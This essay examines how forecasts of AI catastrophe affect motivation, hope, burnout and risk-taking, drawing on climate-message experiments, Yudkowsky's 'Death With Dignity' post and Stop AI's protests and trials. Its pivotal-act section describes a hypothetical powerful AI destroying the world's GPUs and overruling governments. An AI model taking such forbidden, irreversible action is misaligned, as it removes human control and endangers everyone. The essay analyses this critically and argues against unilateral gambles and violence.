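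The drop in tree planting after the gloomy message is consistent with helplessness, fatigue or both, and the experiment can't separate them. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a few trees may have seemed futile beside such a huge problem. But people also planted fewer trees after an appeal to work together, and after writing a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing for the climate. Neither exercise tells anyone that the situation is hopeless. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Adjusting for the time spent removed some of the apparent harm, but not all of it.

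In a linked experiment, behavioral scientists and members of the public tried to predict the results for American participants. The scientists predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting, even compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect. People who are sure that doom forecasts demoralize or motivate others are probably overconfident.

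In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of 17 messages and exercises on political and other collective action. The study involved 31,324 US residents, and a control group watched a video about tying knots. The most consistently successful message described how climate campaigners had helped to win the Inflation Reduction Act, a large US climate law of 2022, and said that taking part makes people happier and brings them closer to others. It raised an index of public advocacy, which included joining mailing lists and promising to attend marches, by 10 percentage points, and an index of political advocacy by 6 points.

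A message that combined frightening predictions with possible solutions and an appeal to fairness did less well. But describing a danger evidently doesn't prevent a message from working, because another of the more successful messages followed a threat with an action. It corrected people's misperceptions about how much climate change could harm them. Participants wrote about the problem most likely to disrupt their lives, and then about ways they might get involved. This raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by 6 points. The happy campaign message raised both efficacy and positive emotion, and in follow-up experiments the two together had a larger effect than either alone.

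Promises to march or fly less are easy to make, so Goldwert and colleagues also measured two real actions. Participants could write a letter to their political representative, which the researchers delivered, or donate money they could otherwise have kept to an environmental organization. The campaign message was not the most effective for either. Presenting climate action as patriotic increased letter writing the most. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share of participants who wrote from 41% to about 47%. The message that increased donations the most called America's natural treasures pure and sacred, and it was effective among Republicans too. Some of the differences among the leading messages could be due to chance, but the message that gets the most promises may not get the most letters.

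It is also unclear whether any of these effects last. The researchers contacted participants again after two weeks and could not detect a difference between the control group and the other groups. Only about a quarter responded, too few to tell whether the effects had disappeared or only shrunk.

### Raising the number

In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) varied the forecast itself, which neither of the earlier studies did. The change is like publishing a p(doom) of 40% instead of 10%. In April 2024, they showed 3,019 people in Spain a graph of global temperatures up to the year 2100. Some saw warming of 1.5 degrees Celsius and read that extreme weather would become 15% more common. Others saw warming of up to 4 degrees and read that extreme weather would increase by 200%. All of them then rated, from 0 to 10, their support for state funding of climate policies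 such as renewable power plants, and for higher taxes to pay for them.

The size of the forecast made no significant difference to either rating. People who saw the catastrophic scenario were neither more nor less willing to pay than people who saw the mild one. In a second experiment, with 3,997 people in 2025, the researchers kept the warming at 2.5 degrees and varied the kind of disaster they mentioned. Mentioning torrential rain, floods or heatwaves made no difference, and the effects of mentioning wildfires and droughts were inconsistent.

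This suggests that a scarier number neither mobilizes people, as some forecasters hope, nor makes them give up, as others fear. It may also mean that one graph is easy to ignore. Rodon and colleagues think their scenarios were too abstract, and that 2100 may have seemed too far away. Forecasts of AI doom often concern the next few years and describe the reader's own death, which is harder to see as a problem for other people.

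An average of zero can also hide opposite reactions, as the small average change in Malawi did. Rodon and colleagues checked for this and found no difference between left-wing and right-wing respondents, or between people with more and less political knowledge. But they did not compare people who thought climate policy would work with people who thought it wouldn't, the two groups that should react in opposite ways according to Witte's model.

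### "It is bad" and "it is too late"

A warning about 4 degrees of warming is alarming but leaves open the possibility of preventing it, while a claim that the world will warm by 4 degrees whatever anyone does directly undermines response efficacy, the belief that action would work. Conditional and unconditional forecasts of AI doom differ in the same way. The large climate experiments tested messages that left room for prevention.

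Researchers in the United States tested a message closer to fatalism on a nationally representative sample of 1,760 people. Before asking about support for the Inflation Reduction Act, they had some participants read that climate change was moving faster than feared and might soon outpace our ability to adapt, and that humans were causing a mass extinction. Political independents who read this message supported the law less than other independents did. The researchers reported no such drop among Democrats or Republicans.

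An effect in one group out of three might be due to chance. Mentioning that President Biden and leading Democrats were behind the law reduced support more widely, among both Republicans and independents. The fatalistic paragraph also did not describe the cause as lost, and participants then read that the law could help cut US carbon emissions by 40% from 2005 levels by 2030. So the experiment is weak evidence that grim language can reduce support for a policy, and it shows little about people who believe it is already too late. The opinion piece that called COVID-19 unstoppable was blunter, and its readers were no less willing to support lockdowns than people who had read nothing.

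The kind of fear may also matter. In the 63-country experiment, researchers asked 418 British participants how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, and analyzed this group separately. People who felt more fear supported climate policies more, while people who felt more dread supported them less. One interpretation is that dread is fear so intense that people defend themselves against it, as a smoker does by throwing away the leaflet.

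The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. The researchers asked about emotions in general rather than feelings about the climate, and they asked at the end of the survey, after people had given their views on policy. With ten emotions and three outcomes, one or two statistically significant links would be unsurprising even if no emotion mattered. Together, the ten emotions and gender explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support, and they did not significantly predict tree planting. Helplessness, the emotion on the list closest to fatalism, had no significant link with any outcome.

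### Why a career is different

The messages in the advocacy study took four or five minutes, and the most demanding acts in the climate experiments were writing a letter, donating some money and checking a few pages of numbers. An AI safety researcher may think about catastrophe every working day for ten years. Over that time, the fear could fade with familiarity or build up into exhaustion, and no experiment with a single short message can show which. The health studies are slightly encouraging because Tannenbaum and colleagues found effects on repeated acts and on outcomes measured more than two weeks later, though deciding to exercise more is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career.

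Researchers' sense of efficacy also comes from their own experience, whereas a study participant may learn from one paragraph that climate campaigns succeed. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years has seen which of their own experiments failed and whether any company used the ones that worked, and a reassuring or gloomy sentence is unlikely to outweigh that.

Fear control among professionals, if it happens, may not look like giving up. A smoker can throw away a leaflet, but a safety researcher can't easily avoid the subject without resigning. The researcher could still publish papers and work long hours while drifting toward a problem that is comfortable to work on and has little to do with the catastrophe they fear. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because they recorded people's opinions, their intentions or whether they performed a particular act, and not which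 problems they would choose to work on.

Surveying the people who now work on AI safety would not be enough to show whether despair makes people give up, because the survey would miss anyone who had already left the field in despair. Some of those who remain may also stay for the salary or their colleagues, whatever they think of the odds. A better study would follow people from the start of their careers, regularly ask them for their p(doom) and how much difference they think their own work makes, and record who leaves or changes direction. Even then, a researcher might become gloomier because their project was failing, and the gloom could be mistaken for the cause of the failure.

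## What keeps people working when they think the odds are poor?

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, the discussion site he started. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

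Yudkowsky endorsed a comment that identified only the post's title and the last answer in its question-and-answer section as jokes. In that answer he had invited readers to take the whole post as a joke, which its date also let them do. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, writes that he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly everything in the post on other days.

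### Dignity points

Few people can work hard to double a chance of survival so small that it still rounds to 0% afterward. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed scoring a project by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival, and called the gain "dignity". Doubling the odds adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. Going from one in a million to two in a million therefore scores the same as going from 50% to 67%, although the first adds a millionth to the chance of survival and the second adds 17 percentage points.

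One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah's research on reading what goes on inside neural networks. If that research led to a warning at an AI company and the managers found reasonable-sounding excuses to go ahead anyway, he argued, everyone would still die, but with more dignity than if nobody had looked. He acknowledged that his picture of AI might be wrong in some way that made survival easier. If so, a world with more dignity would be better able to take advantage of it, though he told readers not to get their hopes up.

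Much of the post is a warning about ethics. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die might decide they have nothing to lose by lying to supporters or breaking the law. Yudkowsky answered that such schemes don't save the world in practice, so the person would give up their ethics for nothing. He compared them to robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people asked about the consequences will think only of the grateful poor, and forget the chance of getting caught or what happens to a society where nobody can safely store money. He advised those people to stop calculating consequences and ask what decent behavior would be. He meant the question of whether a plan is dignified to give the right answer faster. His argument depends on his confidence that no unethical plan would work, so it is weaker for someone who thinks they have found an exception.

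### How readers reacted

Many readers found the post crushing, and one said it had brought them to tears. A computer science student at MIT was choosing a career with two friends, and wrote that the post had convinced two of the three not to work on alignment. Ladish spoke to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail.

Other readers reacted in the opposite way. Two wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they now saw that the experts had no solution. A third was relieved to stop having to believe that things would work out, and thought people were more creative without that pretense. One of the most popular replies did not dispute the odds but rejected the post's attitude as giving up. The commenter wanted to fight for a wonderful future and expected to fight less hard for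 dignity.

About two weeks later, Ruby (2022) reported in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* that people were deciding to enter the field and that the number of AI posts on LessWrong had risen significantly. AI companies had also published impressive results in those weeks, so it's unclear how much of this was due to Yudkowsky. Ruby advised readers to form their own view of the risk and avoid rash action. One commenter felt unable to judge the prevailing opinion on LessWrong, which seemed to be that they were going to die and should quit their job and borrow money for a machine learning degree.

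These comments show that one forecast can push people in opposite directions, as news about HIV did in Malawi. They can't show which reaction was more common, since someone who loses interest in AI safety has little reason to post about it.

### Does the score solve the problem or rename it?

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives the best short case for the idea. It lists three options for a person paralyzed by poor odds. Changing their psychology would be ideal but very hard. They could make themselves believe that survival is likely, but one false belief leads to others, and they would start making bad predictions about AI. Or they could change their goal from survival to raising the log-odds of survival. Survival is all or nothing, but a gain in log-odds can be any size, so there is always something to achieve. The new goal can also lead people astray, but probably less than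 a false belief would.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how measuring dignity in log-odds of survival could lead people to make bad choices. One plan might give a 0.5% chance of survival, while a gamble is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log-odds are about two-thirds of a bit lower, so someone trying to maximize dignity would turn it down. They might also avoid learning things. A researcher who starts at 0.55% and then finds out which of the two cases is true loses 0.8 bits on average, even though the discovery hurts nobody and might show what to do next.

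Yudkowsky replied that dignity is for the short term, and that in the long term only the probability of survival matters. He compared it to betting a fraction of one's money at a time, which makes sense because winnings compound, and gains in log-odds build on one another in a similar way. Starting from a 0.1% chance of survival, ten projects that each double the odds would raise it to just over 50%. The first would add only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth about 17, but the tenth couldn't add that much without the other nine.

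But this gives the first project its value only if the other nine are likely to follow. Yudkowsky expected a handful of useful projects, then more bad news, then death. And as the commenter pointed out, someone who expected a long run of gains should already think survival is much likelier than 0.1%. If a researcher's 0.1% already takes future work into account, the project still raises the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, and calling that gain dignity doesn't make it a stronger reason to work.

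Awarding points for dignity might still help as a habit, because people enjoy earning points and a career with no reward until the very end is hard to sustain. A commenter on Ladish's post suggested that when every plan seems to have a 0% chance, people can't tell which is the least hopeless but may still be able to tell which is more dignified. This could be tested, though there seems to be no experiment on it.

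How hard Yudkowsky himself worked followed the probability of survival more closely than the points. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and had burned himself out to some degree. Now that the odds looked far worse, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. His explanation was that effort matters most where the success curve is steep, as the p(1 − p) calculation implies. Someone who cared only about bits would have no reason to slow down unless the bits had become harder to earn.

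### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy for the sake of argument but disliked the name. "Dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting, and dignity meant little to him next to dying. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind can try to lose slowly, which nearly always ends in defeat. Or the player, knowing that defeat is likely, can look for "outs", the few cards that could still win the game, and play as though one of them is coming.

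Commenters objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows humanity's outs. A person who assumes that the one rescue they can think of is the only one possible may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another commenter imagined a hundred people playing to different outs and getting in each other's way. Ladish agreed that finding outs was very hard and said he knew of none at the time, so he was working on things that an out might require. By then his advice was close to "do useful research and stay alert", as one critic had more or less predicted. He still thought the name mattered, because he saw too few people trying to come up with good plans and thought Yudkowsky's talk of dying discouraged them.

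### Hope without optimism

Both men were arguing partly about hope. Yudkowsky told readers not to focus their emotions on survival, and in the 60-second summary "hope" means believing that survival is likely. Philosophers usually call that optimism. Most of them start from the view that hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. A patient can hope for a cure that she thinks has a 1% chance of working, but she is an optimist only if she expects it to work. So Ladish was right that hope is compatible with long odds, even those implied by Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

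Hope must involve more than wanting something and thinking it possible, though. Adrienne Martin, in *How We Hope* (2014), discusses cancer patients who join an early drug trial with the same wish to be cured and the same tiny chance. One may hardly think about a cure, while the possibility keeps another going. Martin argues that the second patient treats the chance as good enough to justify daydreaming and planning around it. Luc Bovens, in *The Value of Hope* (1999), also thinks that hoping involves picturing what one hopes for. Ladish deliberately pictured a glorious future, which helped him get up in the morning.

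Philip Pettit's *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) describes a stronger kind of hope, in which people act as if success were more likely than the evidence suggests so that they don't lose heart with every piece of bad news. This could help a researcher keep working through a bad year. But it is close to a habit Yudkowsky warned against, of assuming away each unpleasant fact because "we're doomed otherwise". Someone who makes five such assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Pettit's kind of hope is safer if the researcher remembers their actual estimate of success and uses it to choose between projects.

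Hope is easy to justify at low odds, but spending a career on the work is harder to justify. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the Secular Solstice (a midwinter gathering popular in this community), Speyer worries that when the odds are extremely low, appealing to a wonderful future becomes a version of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something so terrible that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify paying. But low odds alone don't make effort foolish. Speyer estimates that the chance of a serious crash on a short drive is about one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still worth it. Speyer also suspects that people dismiss some chances as too small to matter because they are too small to feel.

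### Changing the mood instead of the goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to using dignity points as motivation. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022), a collection of advice on coping, quotes his reply to Yudkowsky. Turner pointed out that no theorem about rational agents requires someone who expects a terrible future to feel glum. People in a tragedy are supposed to be miserable, he wrote, but we aren't in a story and can do whatever makes us strongest and happiest. If he is right, dignity points are a consolation for despair that people don't have to feel. For some people, though, the despair doesn't seem optional. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that, given how their mind worked, they couldn't face reality without feeling terrible, and that they were going drinking.

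Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had earlier advised people to "detach the grim-o-meter", that is, to stop basing their mood on the state of the world. Feeling worse when an experiment fails is useful because it prompts you to change something, but a mood that tracks the fate of humanity may stay dark for ten years whatever you do. Ladish said he had detached his grim-o-meter because it wasn't helping. Soares was not recommending indifference, and in a passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he treats despair as a reminder that there is something worth saving.

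Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" defines victory as something a person can control, which is having done the best you could with what you had. By that standard, the end of the world is still a tragedy, but it "can't quite cut at the core of you". This is an old Stoic idea. In Cicero's *On Ends*, a Stoic compares the good person to an archer whose aim is to do everything possible to shoot straight, whether or not the arrow hits. Unlike dignity points, this standard doesn't depend on a guess about how much a project helps. It may keep someone going, but a person can do their best at useless work, so they need another standard, such as the effect on the odds, to decide what to work on.

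Some people don't need consolation to keep working. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher in the collection, thinks most people panic when they first take the problem seriously, but he describes himself as someone who sees a cliff with no clear path up and wants to climb it. A worse forecast might make someone like him more eager to work on the problem.

"Consider chilling out in 2028", which the writer Valentine posted on LessWrong in June 2025, suggests that part of the community's focus on doom is emotional, and that AI gives people an outlet for distress that has other causes. Valentine had earlier argued in "Here's the exit" that if your body is in emergency mode but nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect your survival, you are not seeing your situation accurately. The 2025 post proposes that people seriously reconsider the focus on doom if 2028 arrives and things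 feel much as they did in 2025.

Some people probably worry about AI for personal reasons, and others may dismiss the risk for personal reasons, but neither is evidence of how large the risk is. Setting a date is a good idea because it stops people from postponing the predicted catastrophe forever without noticing. But a quiet 2028 would be strong evidence only against forecasts of disaster by then. In 2022, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he would admit a mistake if two years passed without serious danger. He said that his timelines were mostly longer than that, and that he would happily concede if they were both alive and free in twenty years.

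### Burnout

There is very little data on burnout, anxiety or resignations among AI safety workers. No published study seems to compare these workers' mental health with their p(doom), or to count how many leave because they have lost hope. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post guessed, without data, that thinking about doom every day hurts 10% to 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly".

The remaining evidence is personal testimony. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, published in April 2025, Ruby stood by the advice from 2022 but said it wasn't a full answer to the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone and everything within a decade or two. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, had thought about AI safety for years without feeling afraid. After GPT-4 came out, he pictured what could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days.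 He kept campaigning, but said he sometimes had to hide from the truth to function.

Meindertsma suspects that the field attracts people who can think about horrors without feeling them. If so, a survey of current workers would underestimate how badly the same beliefs could affect most people. Workers may also keep quiet about their distress. *feelings about the end of the world* observes that people in this community talk about probabilities far more than emotions, partly because they don't want to sound extreme or crazy.

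When someone quits, the forecast may not be the reason. One PhD student who feared AI would kill him also felt lonely, because nobody in his lab took the idea seriously. A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. A psychotherapist who moved into AI governance had considered giving up because so many talented people were competing for the same jobs. He stayed partly because he felt as if his house were on fire, and partly because the work was more fun than anything else he could imagine.

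Anna Salamon, another writer in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, argues that for most people it doesn't make sense to treat AI as an emergency and "borrow from the future" by working to exhaustion, because their work will be needed for years. Someone who does 50% more work for one year and then can't work for two has done half as much as a colleague who kept a normal pace. But someone who is sure that only one year is left would expect to get more done by overworking, so very short timelines could cause burnout even among people who still think they can win.

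## Does pessimism push people toward desperate gambles?

Someone who expects to lose may take bigger risks instead of working longer hours. An ice hockey team that is a goal behind with a minute left often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. The opponents are then more likely to score again, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team that was ahead would be foolish to do the same. Removing the goalkeeper is a high-variance strategy, meaning that it has a small chance of greatly improving the outcome and a large chance of failing or making it worse.

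Pessimism about AI could have the same effect. If humanity has a 10% chance of survival, a reckless plan can lower that chance by at most ten percentage points, compared with ninety if the chance is 90%. Even a calm person could therefore support a plan at 10% that they would reject at 90%.

Other gamblers help themselves at someone else's expense. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection", and George Downs and David Rocke analyzed it in a 1994 paper on leaders and war. Suppose a president knows that a war is going badly and that voters will remove him if he makes peace now. Fighting on will probably kill thousands more people for nothing, but it might bring a victory that saves his career. He fights on because losing the war would be no worse for his career than making peace. Voters can't easily stop him, because he knows more than they do about how the war is going.

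An activist who expects everyone to be dead in three years is in a similar position. A long prison sentence or a ruined reputation matters little to that person if the forecast is right, but if it's wrong, the activist has to live with the consequences, and so do any bystanders who got hurt and any colleagues whose cause now looks dangerous.

People also take bad bets because they hate losing. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 Israeli pounds to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000. The choices were hypothetical, but the results became a basis of prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk.

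It's less clear that this applies to extinction. The gamblers in the experiment could hope to lose nothing instead of 3,000, whereas here the only outcomes are survival and extinction. Someone who works through the probabilities would pick the plan with the highest overall chance of survival. Prospect theory would matter if people felt a fall in that chance as a loss in itself. A researcher whose estimate of survival had dropped from 60% to 10% might then accept a bad bet to get back to 60%. That seems plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested it.

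### What if the pessimist is wrong?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of survival and a safe plan would raise it to 12%. A gamble has a 20% chance of raising it to 50% and an 80% chance of cutting it to 5%. The overall chance of survival with the gamble is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%, so the gamble is the better plan.

Now suppose the chance of survival is 60%. The safe plan raises it to 62%. The gamble has a 20% chance of raising it to 90% and an 80% chance of cutting it to 30%, so the overall chance of survival with the gamble is 42%.

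| Chance of survival at the start | With the safe plan | With the gamble | Cost of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| 60% | 62% | 42% | 20 points |

Someone who gambles because they wrongly believe the odds are 10% lowers humanity's chances by 20 percentage points, while someone who plays safe because they wrongly believe the odds are 60% lowers them by 2. A person unsure which figure is right should therefore gamble only if they are more than about 91% confident that it is 10%.

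The ten-to-one ratio depends on the numbers I have assumed for the gamble's payoff, so it shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

If success raised the chance of survival from 10% to 90% rather than 50%, the gamble would be worth 22%, and a confidence of about 67% would be enough to justify it. In general, though, a failed gamble can do more damage when there is more to lose.

The gamble's 20% chance of success is also a guess. If humanity starts with a 10% chance, the gamble beats the safe plan only if it succeeds more than about 16% of the time. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, it leaves humanity with a 9.5% chance, which is worse than doing nothing. A desperate person who has just thought of a plan is in a poor position to judge whether its chance of success is 20% or 10%.

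Several people gambling at once can do more harm than any of them expects. In the example, each failure halves the chance of survival. If that chance starts at 60% and three groups gamble, the odds are about even that all three fail and reduce it to 7.5%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If 50 people could each carry out a harmful plan alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one, there is a 92% chance that at least one goes ahead. Someone tempted to act alone should therefore ask why equally well-informed people with the same goals have held back.

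### Pivotal acts and enforcement by states

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects. In the usual version, the first group to build a powerful and obedient AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His best-known illustration, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI systems. He offered it to show how much power such an act would take, and said it was not what he would do.

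The argument for a pivotal act rests on more than pessimism about the odds. If one careless developer can kill everyone, a developer can't protect the world just by being careful, because somebody else will build the dangerous system a few months later. But the plan is still an enormous gamble, because the group attempting it would need an AI strong enough to overrule governments. If the group were wrong about whether the AI was obedient, the attempt itself could cause the catastrophe.

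Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that even intending a pivotal act does harm. A company that plans to shut down its rivals by force gives them a reason to race it and governments a reason to treat it as a threat. Critch preferred to spread the job among many institutions. If he's right, the plan lowers the odds of a good outcome before anyone carries it out, which people can easily miss if they compare only success and failure.

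In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that governments should ban large AI training runs worldwide. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent those runs. He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, and he has rejected violence by individuals.

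Whether the proposal is a desperate gamble depends on what one expects superintelligence to do. Someone who thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone can reasonably accept a small risk of nuclear war, which many people would survive. Someone who puts the danger at 5% would need the risk of war to be far smaller. It also depends on whether other countries believe the threat. If they do, no bombing is needed, but a strike on a nuclear power that didn't believe it could start a nuclear war.

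### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent worldwide ban and uses civil disobedience to pursue it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business* describes its best-known blockade. On February 22, 2025, protesters chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Police offered to let them continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain.

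One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at a local college for over 40 years. In KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, she links the blockade to her and her co-defendants' belief that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and asks what anyone else who believed that would do.

That is a forecast of a near and terrible danger, but it doesn't necessarily mean the odds are poor. According to KQED, members of the group often cite Geoffrey Hinton's 20% estimate, which leaves an 80% chance that AI doesn't wipe us out. At those odds, the hockey team's reasoning doesn't apply. The group's case depends more on how much is at stake and how little time is left.

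The blockade wasn't much of a gamble, either. It took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, and the protesters themselves faced most of the consequences. They mainly wanted attention. Guido Reichstadter, who co-founded the group, said that the blockades had drawn attention around the world. Attention at home was modest. Gazetteer SF reported in *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* that it was the only news outlet to attend the group's press conference when Kaufmyn's trial opened.

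The protesters did not deny blocking the door. Before an earlier trial date, Stop AI had announced that it would argue necessity, on the grounds that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. The necessity defense excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, the defendant must also have had no adequate legal alternative, and a reasonable person must have been able to see the act as necessary.

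A high p(doom) therefore supports only the part of the necessity defense that concerns how bad the harm would be, not whether chaining a door would prevent it or whether lobbying would work better. California courts have been wary of such arguments in other protest cases. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* reports that the court rejected the defense but thought the defendant should have been able to argue to the jury that he had honestly but wrongly believed the law allowed him to trespass.

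Kaufmyn's jury convicted her on all four counts, even though the AI researcher Stuart Russell had testified as an expert witness. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jurors did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said the judge dismissed one count over free-speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven.

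She entered jail on August 14, and International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. This must mean the first to serve a sentence, since Reichstadter had already been in the county jail in December 2025, accused of violating an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn said the group was now turning from AI executives to city legislators, who have the power to stop the companies. She had blocked a door because of the forecast, and it was now leading her toward ordinary politics.

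The forecasts probably explain why these activists chose AI as their cause better than they explain why they chose to break the law. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that Reichstadter went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in April 2022 and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge that June to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kaufmyn had protested for decades against nuclear weapons and US policy in Central America. Still, fear of AI may have made them willing to sacrifice more. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign and later fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters.

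### Threats and violence

The allegation against Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, is much more serious. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. The group publicly warned that he might get a weapon. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. There is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

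In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters about an hour later. Prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty.

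The evidence of a link to doom forecasts is stronger here than in most such cases. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that the accused man had a manifesto warning of humanity's "extinction" by AI. But his lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both claims could be true, because a person with psychosis may build a delusion out of whatever frightening ideas are around. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

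Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Fortune reported that it was unclear whether the shot had anything to do with him, so it shouldn't count as evidence about AI fears.

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. One read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Pause AI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there, several months before the attack.

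### Do doom forecasts cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of both groups, thinks they share responsibility. She told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent shouldn't be surprised when someone takes extreme action, because apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious followers without ever calling for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment, as he says happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence in the 19th century after nobody listened to them.

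Weiss-Blatt is right that a forecast can contribute to violence without recommending it. The manifesto makes it plausible that one did in this case, but one plausible case does not establish a general effect. Far more people have heard that AI may kill everyone than have threatened anybody over it, and nobody knows how many of the few who made threats would otherwise have made them over something else. Many people are also angry about AI for other reasons, such as jobs and the environment. A useful study would compare people with similar histories of activism and mental illness who did and did not come to expect extinction. Even a very small effect per person could matter, since one attacker can kill many people.

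Believing that a danger is enormous doesn't give anyone a reason to think that violence would reduce it. Critics sometimes overlook this when they argue that anyone who really believed the forecasts would turn to violence, so peaceful believers must be insincere. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, compared the companies to people holding a gun to everyone's head, yet he called only for nonviolent action. The comparison is risky, because most people think they may use force against a gunman. But killing one executive would leave the other companies, their computers and their investors in place. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's warning that unethical schemes don't save the world in practice applies especially to violence by individuals.

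The attack on Altman's home also hurt the campaign for a pause. Holly Elmore, who leads Pause AI US, was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. When she landed, reporters were asking her about the firebombing.

Elmore's history is good evidence that people who share a frightening forecast can still choose different tactics. Kirchner and Reichstadter belonged to Pause AI before they founded Stop AI, and Elmore threw them out because they wanted to break the law. All three feared extinction by AI, but they disagreed about which methods were right and which would work. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, thinks nonviolent organizing matters even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That fits the finding from health research that frightening messages work best when people also hear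 about an action that would help. However, no study has tested whether joining a protest group makes a frightened person less likely to become violent.

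## Do reassuring forecasts make people careless?

Forecasts that catastrophe is likely may cause despair or desperate gambles. People who feel safe because of a reassuring forecast may instead stop being careful. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how often feeling safe has this effect, mostly using evidence from driving.

### Safer cars and riskier drivers

In the late 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety features in new cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. If a crash is less likely to kill you, the time saved by driving fast is more likely to seem worth the risk. Taking less care because you believe the danger has fallen is called risk compensation.

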